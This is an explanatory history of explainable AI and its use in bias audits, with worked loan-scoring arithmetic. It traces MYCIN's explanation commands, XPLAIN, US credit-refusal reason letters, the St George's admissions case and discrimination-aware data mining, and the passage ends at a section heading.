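# How explainable AI began and came to be used for auditing bias

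## What explanation methods and fairness audits each try to find out

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for showing why an AI system produced a particular output. It began in the 1970s with expert systems, programs that applied rules specialists had written and could list the rules behind a conclusion. It revived in the 2010s, when banks, employers and courts were coming to rely on models that computers had fitted to data and that even their makers struggled to understand. Concern about discrimination was part of the reason, because a method that could show why a model refused someone a loan might also show whether race or sex had affected the decision.

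People who check for discrimination already had their own tools. A fairness audit is a structured check of whether a system disadvantages protected groups. In the simplest kind, the auditor counts the favourable decisions for each group and compares the results.

### A model that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank holds records of several thousand past loans. For each borrower, it knows the annual income, the share of that income spent on debt repayments, the years in the current job, and whether the borrower repaid the loan. The first three are input features, which are facts about a person that go into the model as numbers. The model is a formula that turns those features into a score. To train it, a computer tries out values for the numbers in the formula, compares the resulting scores with what past borrowers did, and adjusts the values until people who repaid tend to score high and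 people who defaulted low. The bank can then use the formula to score new applicants.

Suppose training produces a formula that starts at 300 points, adds 4 for every $1,000 of income, subtracts 3 for every percentage point of income spent on debt, and adds 10 for every year in the job. An applicant who earns $40,000, spends 30% of it on debt and has held the job for two years scores 300 + 160 − 90 + 20 = 390.

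To turn a score into a decision, the bank has to choose a threshold, the score at which it starts to approve loans. If it chooses 400, this applicant is refused. That choice depends on how many defaults the bank will accept, and training does not determine it. Moving the threshold from 400 to 380 would change who gets a loan, and quite possibly the gap between groups, without changing any number in the formula. So an auditor who counts approvals is checking the formula and the threshold together, whereas many explanation methods deal only with the score.

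### Why people cannot see how a model works

Anyone who has the formula can redo that sum. A model is opaque when people cannot see why it produces its outputs. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell argued that opacity has three sources.

The most familiar source of opacity is secrecy. A bank may guard its formula as a trade secret, or hide it so that applicants cannot game it. Burrell's next source is a lack of technical literacy. If the bank published its code, most applicants and most judges still could not read it. Another source is complexity. The bank might replace its formula with a neural network, which passes the features through many layers of intermediate sums and can contain millions of trained numbers. An engineer with full access could print every number and still be unable to explain a refusal in a way that a person could follow. Ordinary training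 selects numbers that predict well, and nothing in it pushes the intermediate steps towards concepts that people use.

These sources of opacity need different remedies. A court order or a regulator can deal with secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for a reader's lack of training, but these do little about complexity, the problem most XAI research addresses. A model can also be opaque for only one of these reasons. The short formula above is clear to the bank that owns it, but an applicant cannot examine it if the bank keeps it secret.

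### Explanations built in and explanations added afterwards

That formula is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough that its own workings explain its output. A short list of rules is another example. For an opaque model, people need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces to account for the finished model's output.

Such accounts take several forms, which the 390-point applicant can illustrate. A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Here the numbers could be 160 for income, −90 for debt and 20 for time in the job. These numbers depend on the baseline chosen, however. If the average applicant earns $50,000, this applicant's income contributed −40 points compared with the average, so it counts against the applicant. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision.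 This applicant would have been approved with another $2,500 of income or one more year in the job. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the opaque one, either everywhere or near a single case. The best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, both produce feature attributions, LIME with a local surrogate and SHAP with a formula from game theory.

An interpretable model is its own explanation, but a post-hoc explanation can differ from what the model actually computes. Researchers call how well the two match faithfulness. Suppose a surrogate reproduces an opaque model's decisions for 95 of 100 applicants. For the other five, it gives reasons for decisions the model did not make. Even for the 95, it may reach the same decision in a different way, so agreement on outputs is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

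Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the refusal of a particular applicant, while a global explanation describes the whole model, for instance which features matter most across all applicants. In the points formula the two hardly differ, since $1,000 of income adds 4 points to everyone's score. In a neural network, the same $1,000 might raise one applicant's score a lot and leave another's unchanged, depending on their debts. A local explanation may then apply only to that applicant, and averaging across applicants may produce a global explanation that fits none of them. Discrimination against a group is a pattern across many decisions, so an auditor who starts from local explanations has to collect many of them and find a defensible way to combine them.

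### What the law counts as discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law restricts as a basis for treating people differently. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age among the grounds on which creditors in the United States may not discriminate.

A model can still get information about these attributes from its other inputs after the attributes themselves are removed. In a segregated city, much can be inferred about a resident's race from their postcode, so a model that has the postcode can treat racial groups differently without receiving race as an input. Such an input is called a proxy. Inputs can be proxies to different degrees. Income, for example, also carries some information about sex and race, but few lenders would agree to ignore it.

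American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The leading case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Although the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, the Supreme Court ruled against the company because both requirements disqualified black applicants and employees at a higher rate and neither was significantly related to success in the job.

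*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a legal opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out how a disparate-impact claim now proceeds under Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination. The complaining party must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the complaining party can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

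The same opinion attacks the doctrine as agencies have applied it. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that liability should cover only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, because a broader standard pushes employers to make decisions by race to keep their numbers balanced. The opinion does not have the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), and employers can still face disparate-impact claims. The change has gone further in lending, where the federal credit regulation contained an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, for decades. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that an amendment removing the test took effect on 21 July 2026, and that the court hearing a challenge to the amendment will receive briefs until January 2027. For now, a lender is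 liable under that regulation only for disparate treatment.

### Fairness as a comparison of rates

Statisticians and computer scientists have turned ideas of fairness into conditions that auditors can test. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024), divide these conditions into individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar treatment, and group fairness, which requires some form of parity between demographic groups. Audits mostly use group measures, partly because auditors can apply them without first defining "similar".

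Demographic parity is the simplest group measure. It requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

Whether the applicants would have repaid does not enter into it. Equal error rates bring that in. A lender can make two kinds of mistake, refusing someone who would have repaid and approving someone who goes on to default, and the condition requires each mistake to be equally common in both groups:

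P(refused | would repay, group A) = P(refused | would repay, group B)

P(approved | would default, group A) = P(approved | would default, group B)

These are different demands, and one set of decisions can meet the second while failing the first.

### One audit by hand

If the bank approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 36 of 100 in group B, the approval rates are 60% and 36%, so demographic parity fails. Auditors measure the gap with the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the rate of the most favoured group. Group B's impact ratio is 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60.

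The usual threshold for that ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion. Under the Guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact (EEOC, 2024). A ratio of 0.60 is well below that 0.80 threshold. Group B would have needed 48 approvals to reach it, 12 more than it got. The Guidelines cover employment, so applying the rule to loans extends it beyond its original scope.

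The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and the Guidelines allow exceptions. A gap too small to break the rule may still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a gap that breaks the rule may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. In the example, with 100 applicants in each group, the gap between 60% and 36% is about 3.4 standard errors wide, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand audits. With 25 applicants in each group, 15 approvals against 9 give the same rates and the same ratio of 0.60, but the gap is only 1.7 standard errors wide, short of the conventional cut-off of about 2.

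The ratio can also hide a large difference in refusal rates, whatever the sample size. If a bank approves 98% of one group and 90% of the other, the impact ratio is 0.92, which looks acceptable, but the bank refuses members of the second group five times as often.

The Guidelines may be rescinded. The Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional in June 2026, while noting that they were still in effect. The EEOC's regulatory agenda includes a proposal to rescind them, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The federal government's personnel office, OPM (2026), has already removed references to them from its own hiring regulations. Anyone could still use the Guidelines' arithmetic if they were rescinded.

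Now add some facts that a bank would rarely have: how many applicants in each group would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 60 | 36 |
| Would have repaid | 75 | 45 |
| Would have repaid, but refused | 15 | 9 |
| Would have defaulted, but approved | 0 | 0 |

The bank wrongly refuses 20% of good payers in each group (15 of 75 in group A and 9 of 45 in group B) and approves no defaulters in either. The error rates are equal, but the impact ratio is still 0.60. Someone who thinks a lender should judge only an applicant's risk will find these decisions fair, but someone who asks why fewer people in group B can repay, and whether past refusals contributed, may well disagree. A bank also never learns whether the people it turned away would have paid, so the lower rows of the table usually have to be estimated.

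To calculate the impact ratio, the auditor needed only the decisions and a group label for each applicant, not the formula, the features or an explanation. Deck and colleagues make the same point in disputing the belief that fairness depends on explanation. They argue that the distribution of a model's classifications can by itself show whether the model meets a formal fairness criterion.

The count doesn't show why the approval rates differ. Suppose three banks each approve 60 applicants from group A and 36 from group B. The first subtracts points from everyone in group B. The second has no record of group membership, so a feature attribution for it could not exist, but the bank marks down the postcodes where group B lives. The third uses the points formula above, and group B has lower incomes and heavier debts. An auditor who sees only decisions and group labels gets a ratio of 0.60 for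 all three. Yet the first bank is engaging in disparate treatment, the third has at least the start of a business justification, and the judgment on the second depends on why it uses postcodes and what they predict.

Employment law already calls for more than a count of overall outcomes. The Office of Legal Counsel stresses that a complaining party has to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity, and under the Guidelines an employer whose whole selection process has an adverse impact should evaluate its components separately. This is manageable when the components are a written test and an interview, each with its own pass rate, but a neural network that takes in 200 features at once has no such stages to compare. Many researchers have expected XAI to help here. Deck and colleagues examined 175 articles that connect XAI with fairness and found that the claims were often vague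 or poorly matched to what the methods can do. It is therefore still unclear what an explanation of how a model decides adds to a count of whom it favours, and the history of both fields bears on that question.

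## Expert systems that stated their reasons, 1973 to the 1980s

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built MYCIN, the best known of the early expert systems, at Stanford University in the 1970s to help physicians identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose drugs against them. Medical specialists described what they would conclude from particular findings, and the team wrote those judgments as hundreds of if-then rules rather than training MYCIN on past cases.

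Anyone with the program listing could read its rules. But a physician at a terminal saw only a series of questions followed by a recommendation, and could not tell which few rules had led to the recommendation. Early work on explanation mostly involved finding and displaying those rules.

### Working backwards from a goal

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints one of the rules, number 9, both as code and in English. Under this rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and a coccus (round), there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is Neisseria. The rule's certainty factor, 0.8, measures how strongly to believe the conclusion when the premises are definitely true.

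MYCIN applied such rules by backward chaining, working from a goal back to the facts needed to reach it. Suppose the goal is to identify an organism. The program collects every rule whose conclusion concerns the organism's identity and tries them in turn. Testing rule 9 requires the gram stain result, so finding that result becomes a new, lower goal. The program tries any rules that can settle this lower goal, and their premises may create further goals. If no rule can settle it, the program asks the physician, so every question on the screen is about a fact required to test some rule.

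While debugging the program, Shortliffe wanted to see which rule had prompted a question, so he added a command, RULE, that displayed it in the programming language LISP. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of this work by members of the project, the researchers agreed at their weekly meetings that showing the rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician. All the rules drew on a library of 60 building blocks, so the team could write an English template for each block, with blanks for a rule's details. The program could then translate any rule, including ones specialists added later. This was the only kind of explanation MYCIN could give when the first journal article on it appeared in 1973.

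### Climbing and descending the chain of rules

Gorry's group at MIT had built a program that advised on acute kidney failure using decision analysis, which weighs possible actions by the probability and value of their outcomes. The program made good decisions, but in *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making*, published the same year, Gorry (1973) argued that complex clinical problems needed a different approach. He wanted a program to be "able to explain the reasons for its actions" in terms that a physician could understand, because he expected medical experts to improve the program themselves, and they could correct a faulty step only if they could find it. The Stanford team saw the same need among physicians who would only use such a program, and recognised that RULE did not meet it because it displayed one rule without showing what the rule was for.

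Randall Davis, who had joined the project, turned RULE into two commands, WHY and HOW. They became part of TEIRESIAS, his program for examining MYCIN's reasoning and adding to its rules. Both commands used a record the system kept during each consultation, which listed every goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and whether each rule had succeeded. The record formed a tree with the main goal at the top. WHY moved up the tree from the current question towards that goal, and HOW moved back down.

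Scott and colleagues reproduce an exchange between MYCIN and a physician. MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program displays rule 37, listing the premises it has already established separately from the one still open. The established premises are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. The physician types WHY again, and the program moves up a level to show that rule 3 uses the family to work out the organism's identity.

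The physician then goes down the tree, using HOW to find out why the program treated the organism as facultative. Rule 27 had given evidence of 0.8 that it was facultative and 0.2 that it was anaerobic. When the physician uses HOW a last time, to ask about the gram stain, the program displays "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

There was good reason to consider these answers faithful, because they came from a record of the computation itself. According to *Explanation* (1980), a chapter on TEIRESIAS, the program's designers ranked accuracy above ease of understanding and had to resist a temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was less impressive. But the record was incomplete. Rule authors had sometimes ordered a rule's premises so that the program would pursue certain facts first, and nothing in the system marked the rules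 they had adjusted this way. A physician who typed WHY saw the premises but could not learn why they were in that order.

The designers also knew that their method suited only some programs. Replaying a program's steps explains something only if each step means something to the user. If a program diagnosed patients by calculating probabilities with Bayes' theorem, a replay would show a physician arithmetic with no obvious medical meaning. *Explanation* says that designers had to plan for explanation early because nobody yet knew how to add it to an existing system.

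### What physicians wanted from a program

The Stanford team had assumed that physicians would want explanations, and it later checked. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about programs that give clinical advice. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in 1980, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors who had not. They rated 15 statements about what such programs should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). These are the three highest and three lowest averages:

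| Programs should... | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| be able to explain their decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of their own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

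The statements about accuracy demanded perfection, which no human consultant can offer either, and nothing in the list asked physicians to trade ordinary accuracy against explanation. The responses therefore do not show that physicians preferred explanations to correct answers. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a program as accurate as a human expert, provided that they could also interact with it well.

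The sample also leaned towards academic physicians and people already interested in computing. Only 41% of the 149 doctors approached outside the course replied, and Teach and Shortliffe cautioned that they could not generalise with certainty to physicians across the country. The survey recorded what physicians wanted, so it could not show whether an explanation would help them notice a bad recommendation.

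### Why a rule holds

William Clancey, another member of the MYCIN project, ran into a different problem when he tried to use its rules to teach medical students. His tutoring program, GUIDON, could show a student any rule but could not justify it. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey traced this to how MYCIN handled WHY, which it treated as a request for the rule that needed a fact and the goal that the rule served. A student who typed WHY might have wanted to know why the rule was true, but MYCIN had no information about that.

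One of Clancey's examples is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug builds up in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this reason, because the program could withhold tetracycline at the right times without it.

Clancey called this missing layer support knowledge. He found that much of the strategy a good diagnostician uses to decide which possibility to consider first was also missing. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only the order in which the rules had been entered. So when MYCIN asked one question before another, the reason was often just that its rule had a lower number.

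Even a premise in plain English could mislead. Another rule applies if the patient is over 17 and is an alcoholic, which makes age look like a medical factor. Clancey explains that the age premise is there to avoid needless questions about alcohol, because the people who wrote the rule assumed that a patient who was not an adult would not be an alcoholic. A 16-year-old who drank heavily would fall outside the rule. The tetracycline rule also contains an age limit, but that limit rests on a harm specific to young children, while this one rests on a generalisation about how young people behave. Anyone checking whether MYCIN treated an age group unfairly would need to tell the two apart, and could not do so from a printout of the rules alone.

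Clancey reports that physicians, when asked, very often could not say why the rules they believed and followed were correct. The intermediate steps in their reasoning stay much the same from case to case, so experts do not need to go through them. A satisfying justification could also be false. Medical students had long learned to picture bacteria eating glucose, because it helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had since discredited that account, but it still worked as a memory aid.

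Clancey once labelled his printout of Mycin's rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later, he thought a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

### XPLAIN and the missing justifications

At MIT, William Swartout tried to add the missing justifications to the Digitalis Therapy Advisor. The program recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its poisonous one. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. A translation of the program's code could have answered their questions about how it calculated a figure. But one person asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program could not have produced that answer.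 Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compared the program to a cook who follows a recipe successfully without knowing what the baking powder is for.

The programmer who wrote that step had known the reason. Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the program and record its decisions as it did so. His system, XPLAIN, started from two bodies of knowledge. The domain model held facts about causes, for example that low potassium or high calcium in the blood makes a dangerous heart rhythm more likely, as too much digitalis does. The domain principles were general methods. One was, roughly, to give less of a drug when a patient has a finding that adds to a danger the drug also causes.

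To apply this principle, XPLAIN searched the domain model for findings that matched it. It found two, low potassium and high calcium, and for each it wrote a step that checked for the finding and reduced the dose if it was present. It also stored the principle and the causal facts behind each step. When a user typed "why?", XPLAIN could translate these into English.

When the old program requested a patient's calcium level and the user typed "why?", it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. Asked why it needed the potassium level, the new program explained that low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm. Digitalis has the same effect, so the program would reduce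 the dose if potassium was low.

Setting out the reasons also exposed an error. The old program treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as a condition that made patients more sensitive to digitalis. Swartout (1983) recounts in *XPLAIN* that myxedema did not meet the conditions attached to the new principle, so he went back to the medical literature. There he learned that myxedema makes the kidneys remove the drug more slowly, so digitalis accumulates in the body. The old program's trace had described its myxedema step accurately, including the size of the reduction, but had given no sign that the medical reason for the step was wrong.

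XPLAIN rebuilt only major portions of one program, and its justifications could be no better than the facts and principles its authors supplied. Swartout also considered a system that would analyse a finished program and work out the reasons behind it. Such a system might explain any program, even one whose authors had never thought about explanation. But he expected it to need about as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN, and saw that more than one rationale might fit the same code. Researchers who later extracted rules from neural networks had an even harder task, because no programmer's reasons existed to be recovered.

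### Five purposes for explanation

Looking back in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN team listed five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain itself:

- understanding, so that builders and users know what the system contains and how it reaches its conclusions
- debugging, because builders add rules a few at a time and need to find the faulty ones
- education, since people who learn something from a system are likely to use it again
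- acceptance, because users who find the reasoning sensible in test cases are more likely to trust it in new ones
- persuasion, because physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on the advice and sometimes need convincing that it is right

The list does not include detecting discrimination. Debugging comes closest, but in practice a specialist followed one consultation and looked for medical mistakes. A rule could pass that check and still serve one group of patients worse than another. Persuasion may even work against detection, since an explanation meant to win a physician's agreement need not emphasize the weak reasons that someone looking for unfairness would want to see.

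MYCIN did have a feature that such a person could have used. Scott and colleagues describe how a user could ask for a list of all the rules that relied on a particular fact, such as whether the patient had an unexplained fever. Asking the same about age or sex would have shown where the program used those facts in its reasoning, though not whether any group got worse advice.

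## Discrimination found by reading reasons and rules, 1974 to 2010

While the MYCIN team was writing explanations for physicians, the US Congress was deciding whether to make lenders give reasons to the people they refused. Congress wanted reasons partly to guard against discrimination, which was not among the purposes the MYCIN team had listed for explanations. In the 1980s a British regulator found discrimination in a medical school's admissions program, and in 2008 three computer scientists in Pisa published a way to search lending records for it. Nobody called this work explainable AI, but each case involved a scorecard, a program or a set of rules that a person could read directly.

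### A right to reasons for refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, but gave rejected applicants no right to know why they were refused. An older law required a lender to tell them if a credit bureau's report had contributed to the refusal, but not what in the report had counted against them. Leonor Sullivan, a member of the House of Representatives, complained that many people then went to the bureau and found nothing negative in their records. Her proposal to give applicants a right to the reason failed in committee on an 18–18 vote.

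The Senate put such a right in its version of the bill, and it became law in the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*. Since then, a lender that refuses credit has had to give the applicant, at least on request, a statement of the "specific reasons". The same amendments extended the ban on discrimination to the other grounds it covers today, including race and age.

The Senate banking committee set out its purposes in a report kept in a White House file, the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976). The committee thought lenders would be much less likely to make a decision on improper grounds if they knew they might have to explain it. It also expected applicants to learn from the reasons where their credit was weak, and to be able to correct a lender who had acted on wrong information. Having to give reasons was meant to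 deter discrimination before the lender wrote any letter, so it could work even if no applicant ever recognised discrimination in one.

The committee thought a short checklist would do and did not want long personal letters. Its sample included reasons such as "length of employment" and "lack of credit references".

### Taking reasons from a scorecard

Large lenders were increasingly using scorecards, which added up points for eight to twelve facts about an applicant. The scores helped them predict losses. One large retailer wrote off about 7% of the money owed by customers in its lowest score band each year, against less than 1% in its highest. Some senators objected that scorecards judged each applicant by the record of similar people, but most of the committee thought a carefully built scorecard was fairer than loan officers' impressions.

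The amendments allowed a scorecard to use age if the system was statistically sound, but the scorecard could not give an elderly applicant's age a negative value. Anyone with the scorecard could check the second condition by reading the points for age, without counting decisions. Under the amendments, people who sued a lender could still seek its credit standards through the courts.

Congress left the details to the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote them into Regulation B. As *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) explains, a lender must give the "principal reason(s)" for a refusal and may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must be factors the lender scored, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The Board advised that giving more than four reasons was unlikely to help the applicant.

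To get from a total score to a short list of reasons, a lender has to compare the applicant with somebody. Take the applicant from the first section, who scored 390 when the bank required 400. The bank could compare those points with the average applicant's, or with those of a typical applicant who only just passed:

| | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Applicant who just passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
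| Starting points | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Income | 160 | 200 | 164 |
| Debt | −90 | −75 | −84 |
| Years in job | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 390 | 475 | 405 |

The refused applicant scored 40 points lower than the average applicant on income, 30 lower on time in the job and 15 lower on debt, so the letter would list income first. Compared with the applicant who barely passed, the refused applicant scored 6 points lower on debt, 5 lower on time in the job and 4 lower on income, so the letter would list debt first. The arithmetic is right both times, but the refused applicant would probably draw different lessons from the two letters.

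These gaps are feature attributions. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out that a principal-reasons letter is also like a counterfactual explanation in that both highlight some features and withhold others.

The reasons given in a refusal letter can leave out important information. Selbst and Barocas take two examples from Winnie Taylor, who studied the notices in 1980. Taylor imagined a scorecard with eight factors and an applicant who missed the threshold by one point. A slightly better result on any factor would have changed the decision, so all eight could count as principal reasons. She also described a real scorecard that gave 39 points to people who had lived at their address for less than six months, but only 27 to those who had been there for between one and a half years and nearly three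 and a half. Residents did not get 39 points again until they had stayed for seven and a half years. An applicant who read "length of residence" on a refusal letter would be unlikely to guess that moving house might have raised their score.

Selbst and Barocas consider the letters a weak defence against discrimination. A lender that deliberately counted an applicant's race would have to lie about it, which is some deterrent. But a lender that used a proxy could truthfully name the proxy as its reason. An applicant also sees only one refusal, so they cannot tell how often the lender refuses other groups. An auditor with the scorecard could apply it to many applicants and compare the results, but the applicant receives only the letter. American credit law still requires lenders to send the letters.

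### The admissions program at St George's

In December 1986 Dr Burke and Dr Collier, two senior lecturers at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which had powers to enforce Britain's Race Relations Act. They said the school's computer program for screening applicants discriminated against women and people with non-European names. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination, as Lowry and Macpherson (1988) recount in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*.

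Dr Franglen, a member of staff, developed the program to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview. The school also hoped it would remove inconsistencies in how staff chose. Franglen modelled the program closely on the staff's own decisions and adjusted it until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

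The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth and used it in the score that decided who got an interview. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. Of about 2,000 applicants a year, as many as 60 may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school interviewed roughly a quarter of its applicants, so those 60 would be about 4% of the people it rejected at this stage.

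In today's terms, the program was a surrogate model of the selection panel. Lowry and Macpherson stress that it was "merely reflecting" a bias already in the system. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because a program could agree closely with the panel overall and still be harsher than the panel on a small group. Better evidence is that the program was built from an analysis of choices the staff were already making.

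A selector could mark down a foreign name without leaving a record, or perhaps without noticing, but a program can do so only if someone puts the step into the code, where other people can find it. Yet the program had been doing all the initial screening for about four years before the two lecturers went to the Commission. Many of the staff did not know what it contained, and the Commission criticised those who did for failing to report the bias. It recommended that everyone who takes part in selection using a computer program be required to find out what the program contains.

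About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school, and St George's had a better record on race than most of its neighbours. An auditor comparing student numbers would probably have investigated another school first. Those percentages meant little without the share of minority applicants at each school, which nobody could obtain because the application form did not ask about race. The Commission recommended adding the question. Reading the program exposed discrimination at St George's that the existing statistics could not, but this method could not be used to check the other schools, where people still made the selections.

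### Searching decision records for rules

The computer scientists in Pisa dealt with that harder situation, in which an auditor has a record of past decisions but no rule book. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini introduced a method for extracting rules from such records and testing them for discrimination in *Discrimination-aware data mining* (2008), and developed it further in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (2010). The records could come from human decisions, a model's recommendations or a mixture of both.

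The researchers wanted to search for rules because discrimination can be confined to a small niche. A bank might treat men and women alike overall but make it extremely difficult for older women to get car loans. An analyst can test a suspicion like that with ordinary statistics, but only after thinking of it, whereas software can go through the combinations of sex, age and loan type.

A classification rule has the form X → C, where X is a set of facts about a person and C is a decision. Its confidence is the share of people matching X who received that decision:

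confidence(X → C) = (records with both X and C) / (records with X)

To look for discrimination, the method divides X into a protected group, A, and the remaining facts, B, which it calls the context. The extended lift measures how much more common the decision becomes when the rule adds the group to the context:

extended lift = confidence(A, B → C) / confidence(B → C)

In an invented example from the 2010 article, a lender puts 25% of all applicants from New York City in its bad credit class, but 75% of black applicants from the city. The confidence is 0.25 for the city as a whole and 0.75 for black applicants, so the extended lift is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The analyst chooses a threshold in advance, and the method flags any rule whose extended lift reaches it.

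The denominator includes the group itself, which makes the gap look smaller. Of the other 800 applicants, 100 (12.5%) are in the bad class. A black applicant is therefore six times as likely as the others to be in that class, although the lift is only 3.

Lift also depends on whether the analyst looks at good decisions or bad ones. Ruggieri and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of 1,000 German bank customers. Among customers who wanted to buy a used car and had no checking account, 96.3% were in the good credit class, compared with 84.6% of the women in that group who were not single. The lift for good credit is 0.88, which looks harmless because it is close to 1. For bad credit, the shares are 3.7% and 15.4%, and the lift is 4.15. A stricter version of the test uses the larger of the two lifts.

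That 4.15 is based on very few people, however. The published figures imply 13 such women, two of them in the bad class. Another rule had a lift of 9 because, among 18 customers with large savings and one to four years in their jobs, the only two in the bad class were both over 52. When the software was set to include any pattern found in at least 0.3% of the records, or three people, it produced 20 million rules that mentioned a protected group. With so many rules, some will have a high lift by chance. In a follow-up, *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009), the same researchers added tests of statistical significance and showed how to correct discriminatory rules in a rule-based classifier.

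### Finding a proxy without data on race

The method could also find discrimination in records that did not mention race. In 2008 Pedreschi and colleagues applied it to redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods where a minority lives.

The 2010 article continues the New York example. The lender's records show that 95% of applicants from one neighbourhood are in the bad class, and census data show that 80% of its residents are black. Together, these figures indirectly show how the lender treats black applicants there, by setting a minimum for the share in the bad class. Of 100 applicants from the neighbourhood, 80 would be black and only five would avoid the bad class. Even if all five were black, the other 75 black applicants would be in it, so the confidence for black applicants there must be at least 75/80, or about 94%. That is more than 3.7 times the rate for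 the whole city.

The calculation assumes that applicants have the same racial mix as residents. If mostly white residents apply for loans, the 80% figure does not describe the applicants and the limit no longer holds. The result does show that a rule about an address heavily burdens a mostly black group of people. It does not show that the lender treats black and white people within the neighbourhood differently, since nearly all the white applicants could be in the bad class too.

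A mined rule is as easy to read as a line of a scorecard, but it only shows how often something happened, whereas the scorecard is the lender's actual procedure. The lender may never have followed the mined rule. Because the method needs only a record of decisions, it can also work on the decisions of a model that nobody can read. Ten years after their first paper on discrimination, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini co-wrote *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) with Riccardo Guidotti and others. It became one of the leading guides to explaining such models.

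## Explaining trained models that contain no readable rules, 1990 to 2014

The methods built for MYCIN gave researchers little help in understanding how a trained model worked. Those methods displayed rules that specialists had written, whereas training a neural network produces only numbers, called weights.

If the bank from the first section trained a small network on its three facts about each borrower, one of the network's intermediate sums might be 0.7 × income − 1.9 × debt + 0.4 × years in job, set to zero if negative. The final score would be a weighted total of twenty such sums. Loan officers have no word for a sum like that, so printing the steps would not explain a refusal. MYCIN's designers had foreseen this difficulty for programs that calculated probabilities.

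### Growing a tree from a network's outputs

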